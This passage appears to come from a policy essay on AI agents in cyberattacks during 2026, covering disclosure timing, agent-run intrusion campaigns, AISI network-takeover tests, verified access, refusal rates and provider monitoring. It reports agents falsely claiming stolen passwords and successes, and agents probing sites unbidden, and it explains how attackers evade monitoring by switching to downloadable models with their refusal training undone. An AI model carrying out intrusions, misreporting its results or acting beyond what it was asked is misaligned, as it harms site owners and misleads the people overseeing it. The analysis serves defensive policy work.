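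A finished tool is riskier because its user needs little skill. CyberStrikeAI was a free tool for penetration testing with AI agents. In October 2026, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attackers were using it. Its maker, ThreatBook, discontinued the free version in November, but independent copies remain available, according to *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026). Withdrawing the tool may have kept later improvements from attackers, but those who already had a copy could keep using it.

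An instance is a flaw in a particular site or program, and attackers can act on news of one within hours. On 11 May 2026 the makers of PraisonAI, a program for building AI agents, announced a flaw they had already fixed. The security company Sysdig saw someone probing for it 3 hours and 44 minutes later, according to VPN Central's *PraisonAI CVE-2026-44338 Targeted Within Hours of Public Disclosure*. Few users install a fix that quickly. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that in large organisations a fix for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

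| What someone publishes | Who gains, and how soon | What withholding it achieves once capable models are common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Owners and governments, over months of preparation | Very little, because attackers can test the models themselves |
| Method | Unskilled attackers within days, if it is a working tool; owners, if it needs private code | A short delay, and almost nothing once copies have spread |
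| Instance | Attackers, within hours | Time for the owner to fix the flaw |

Capable models make it easier for an attacker to find a flaw without being told about it, but the attacker still has to choose the affected site and look in the right place. It is therefore still worth keeping a flaw in a particular site private until the owner has fixed it.

### Agents in real attacks

In mid-2025, Happe and Cito reviewed the published misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Attackers were using language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information and fixing bugs in malware, but not to invent new kinds of attack.

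That September, Anthropic detected a campaign that its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that AI agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing it.

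False positives were a problem for the attackers too. Claude reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the group had to check its results.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that some cybersecurity critics were sceptical. Outsiders have little to check, since Anthropic's report names no victims and the 80–90% figure comes from the company's own analysis of its records. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and the report ends by recommending AI for defence. But the report gives a rough number of targets as well as successes, which is more than most accounts of agents on live systems offer.

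Outsiders could inspect one 2026 campaign because the attacker's working files were exposed on the internet. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes SecFlow, a system that divided attacks among several agents. Its targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party, but the confirmed break-ins were all in China. The attacker took 822 account records and some patient information from a district government in Beijing, reached data on an education platform, and gained full control of a university's campus card database.

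SecFlow could switch between Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. The agents organised the work, but the break-ins relied on conventional tools, leaked passwords and published flaws. Once, an agent wrongly reported a success, and the system kept assigning tasks based on that report even after more than 27 follow-up tests failed. XBOW's validators are designed to catch this kind of error.

Other campaigns suggest that agents extend an attacker's reach more than the attacker's skill. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one person who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an attacker whose agent looked for targets and launched attacks on its own, though the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

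On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining tools made for authorised testing with cheap downloadable models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency had not seen them exploit any new kinds of weakness, and said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though later tools may be quieter.

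Most of this evidence concerns known flaws and stolen passwords. Anthropic's report describes agents finding flaws in the targets' systems by themselves, but not whether the owners already knew about them. There is good evidence that criminals and spies use agents on live systems, but much less evidence that they find unknown flaws that way.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Published flaws more than doubled in 2026 and a growing share of them were severe, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between publication and attack. If agents mainly helped attackers, exploitation should have risen along with the number of known flaws.

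VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, roughly the same share as before, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But the public record gained more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, more than twice the previous year's total. A steady share therefore means that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

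British officials seem to say the opposite. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that no rise in attacks had matched the record number of fixes. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. These statements may be about the number of attacks, which needn't rise or fall with the number of different flaws that attackers use. The total could also have stayed steady during the "marked rise" later in November, if attackers were using agents for attacks they would previously have carried out by hand.

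Exploitation figures also lag behind the attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite an older study in which attacks on unknown flaws lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. At that pace, many such attacks from 2026 would come to light only in 2027. Public catalogues rarely list errors in a website's own code, so nobody has a comparable exploitation rate for those errors.

### What the strongest models can do

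AISI's December test used Zero Energy, a network that imitates a company with fairly strong security and whose builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. Only in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model AISI had seen complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

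GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that would make the model reliable on this network. The runs don't show how it would do on other networks.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave them extra access at the start. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would face its safeguards, and a large company's staff might notice the attack, though they might also miss it, as Services Australia's staff did. The test is weaker evidence about public websites, because AISI's simulated attacks have generally begun after the attacker has some access to the network.

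OpenAI's own tests come closer to the search for unknown flaws. The company tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' scripts. OpenAI reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws while attacking the published ones. On CyScenarioBench, which requires an attack from start to finish, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

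OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of risk. It had rated earlier models only "High". Under OpenAI's criteria, a model qualifies as "Critical" if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. AISI says the Zero Energy result supports the rating.

Models that anyone can download are some months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that lag holds, downloadable models should be able to match the Zero Energy result by about the middle of 2027. But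 AISI warns that the past gap doesn't show whether they will repeat the unusually large jumps that the best closed models made in 2026.

### A bank and a forgotten club website

Some expect defenders to gain more because an owner can read the site's code, test it freely and fix each flaw for good. Others expect attackers to gain more because an attacker needs only one success, is not bound by a testing scope or review, and can choose from many sites that nobody repairs. Both sides can be right because their arguments apply to different websites.

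A bank has all three of the defenders' advantages. Suppose its site has 50 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If the bank fixes none, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one. If it fixes 45, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the remaining five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If it fixes 49, the chance is 10%. Because the attacker needs to find only one flaw, the bank gets most of the benefit only when it has fixed nearly all of them.

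This calculation assumes that the flaws the bank missed are as easy to find as the rest. If both sides use the same model, the attacker's agent will tend to miss them too, so 41% is too high. If the attacker has a newer model, 41% may be too low. The bank should therefore test again whenever a much stronger model comes out. It also has to keep up with flaws in new code, and nobody knows whether the old ones will run out. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no clear decline in flaws in mature software, and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

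Attackers work without scope limits or review, which helps them even against a bank. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An agent that repairs a payment system can also break it, so a person has to check each change. The group in Anthropic's report could approve an attack within minutes and would have lost little if it failed. But a bank has staff watching for intruders, and they have a good chance of stopping the noisy attacks the NCSC describes before much harm is done.

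If a volunteer built a sports club's website ten years ago and nobody has updated it since, the club has none of the defenders' advantages. It may not have the code or know who could permit a test, and it has nobody to fix a flaw. If the site has three flaws and better models raise an attacker's chance of finding each one from 10% to 50%, the chance of finding at least one rises from 27% to 88%.

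Such sites used to have some protection because they weren't worth an attacker's time. Sabin (2026) observes in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences just by running through old kinds of attack faster. Agents are also cheap enough that an attacker can afford to try such sites. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, a long run on one of its test networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

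The attacker may gain little, since the club's site might hold only a fixture list. But a hijacked site can still harm its visitors or be used in attacks on others. Its hosting company can at least update shared software such as PHP, or take the site offline.

For the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more than defenders across the web, because there are far more sites like the club's than like the bank's. Large organisations that test and repair their own code could still become safer than they were before agents. Policies should be judged partly by whether they help site owners who can't do that work themselves.

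### Restricted release and verified access

In April 2026 Anthropic made Mythos Preview available only to selected partners, which gave them time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. AISI describes the months before downloadable models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

That time helps defenders only to the extent that people use it to fix flaws. By 2 November, nearly seven months later, maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. By AISI's estimate of the usual lag, downloadable models might already have been catching up. The restriction also started late. According to Lbath and colleagues, agents could find, confirm and fix real flaws without human help by October 2025, and downloadable models could find and confirm them within months.

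Restricted release still seems worthwhile for a model far ahead of the rest, since even a partial head start for defenders leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find. Such a release helps the club only with the shared software its site runs, and only if somebody installs the fixes.

Verified access is a more flexible version, in which a company checks people's identities and gives security workers a model with fewer limits. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. The lower tier, Blue, offers GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards, and the higher tier, Red, offers a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 2% for the Blue version of Sol and 1.5% for the public version, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

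The checks therefore make a large difference for people in the Red tier but almost none for those in Blue on advanced work. A tester who needs to prove that a flaw is real may only have access to a model that refuses the task, while attackers use downloadable models that don't refuse. OpenAI does let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their own products and services, so a small business might benefit indirectly if it can afford those. Identity checks can also fail. The NCSC refers to illegal resellers, which shows that some attackers already get access to models through other people's accounts, though it doesn't say that any have reached models like those in Daybreak.

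### Refusals and monitoring

Providers also train models to refuse attacks. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of eight leading models almost never refused in realistic tests involving sensitive services such as healthcare and government. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none of the realistic tasks, which looked like attacks on real services, but it refused every task in an easier set that involved only harmless practice on dummy servers.

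Newer models may do better, but the underlying problem will be hard to solve. Jones and colleagues point out that an agent can't reliably verify whether a user has an owner's permission. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, penetration testers can't use it, and if it takes users at their word, criminals will lie. Jones and colleagues propose that agents should always refuse to attack a few kinds of critical system, such as power grids, always help with obvious practice exercises, and examine the target before deciding about anything else. Under this rule, an agent would refuse to help a hospital test its own website unless the hospital had an exception through verified access.

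Monitoring lets a provider judge a pattern of behaviour instead of a single request. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and alerted affected organisations, but the attackers had already got into several of them. A ban is a minor setback for someone who can switch to another model, as SecFlow's operator could. Attackers can avoid monitoring altogether by using downloadable models, and AISI notes that people can often undo those models' training to refuse harmful requests.

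Refusals and monitoring are much more promising against probing that no user asked for. OpenAI's Medicare agent worked for a company that didn't want a break-in, and the man with the gym booking wasn't trying to get round Claude's safeguards. Users like these won't switch to a less careful model to attack someone. A model that stops when a website refuses its requests would prevent such incidents even if determined criminals used another model.

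### Free testing for small sites

These restrictions on models don't repair the club's website. Governments, hosts or AI companies could pay for agents to test small sites whose owners agree. At AISI's prices for GLM-5.2, a long run on each of 10,000 sites would cost about $460,000. Hiring a professional at $60 an hour to check and fix what the agents found would add about $600,000 if each site took an hour, and many repairs would take longer.

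A programme that pays only for the testing would therefore not cover the larger expense, and it would send small owners reports they can't use. There is also little evidence for AI testing as a public service. When Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed remedies, established secure-design practices had the best support, while remedies built on language models were the least measured. The NCSC also found that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Automatic updates and a properly managed login would probably help many small sites more than an AI agent would.

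Hosting companies are in the best position to arrange both testing and repairs. They can ask for permission to test when a customer signs up, run the agent on a private copy of the site, and install many of the fixes themselves. Some owners will never answer. In those cases, a host could switch off the faulty page if its contract allows, without needing the original programmer or having to understand the code.
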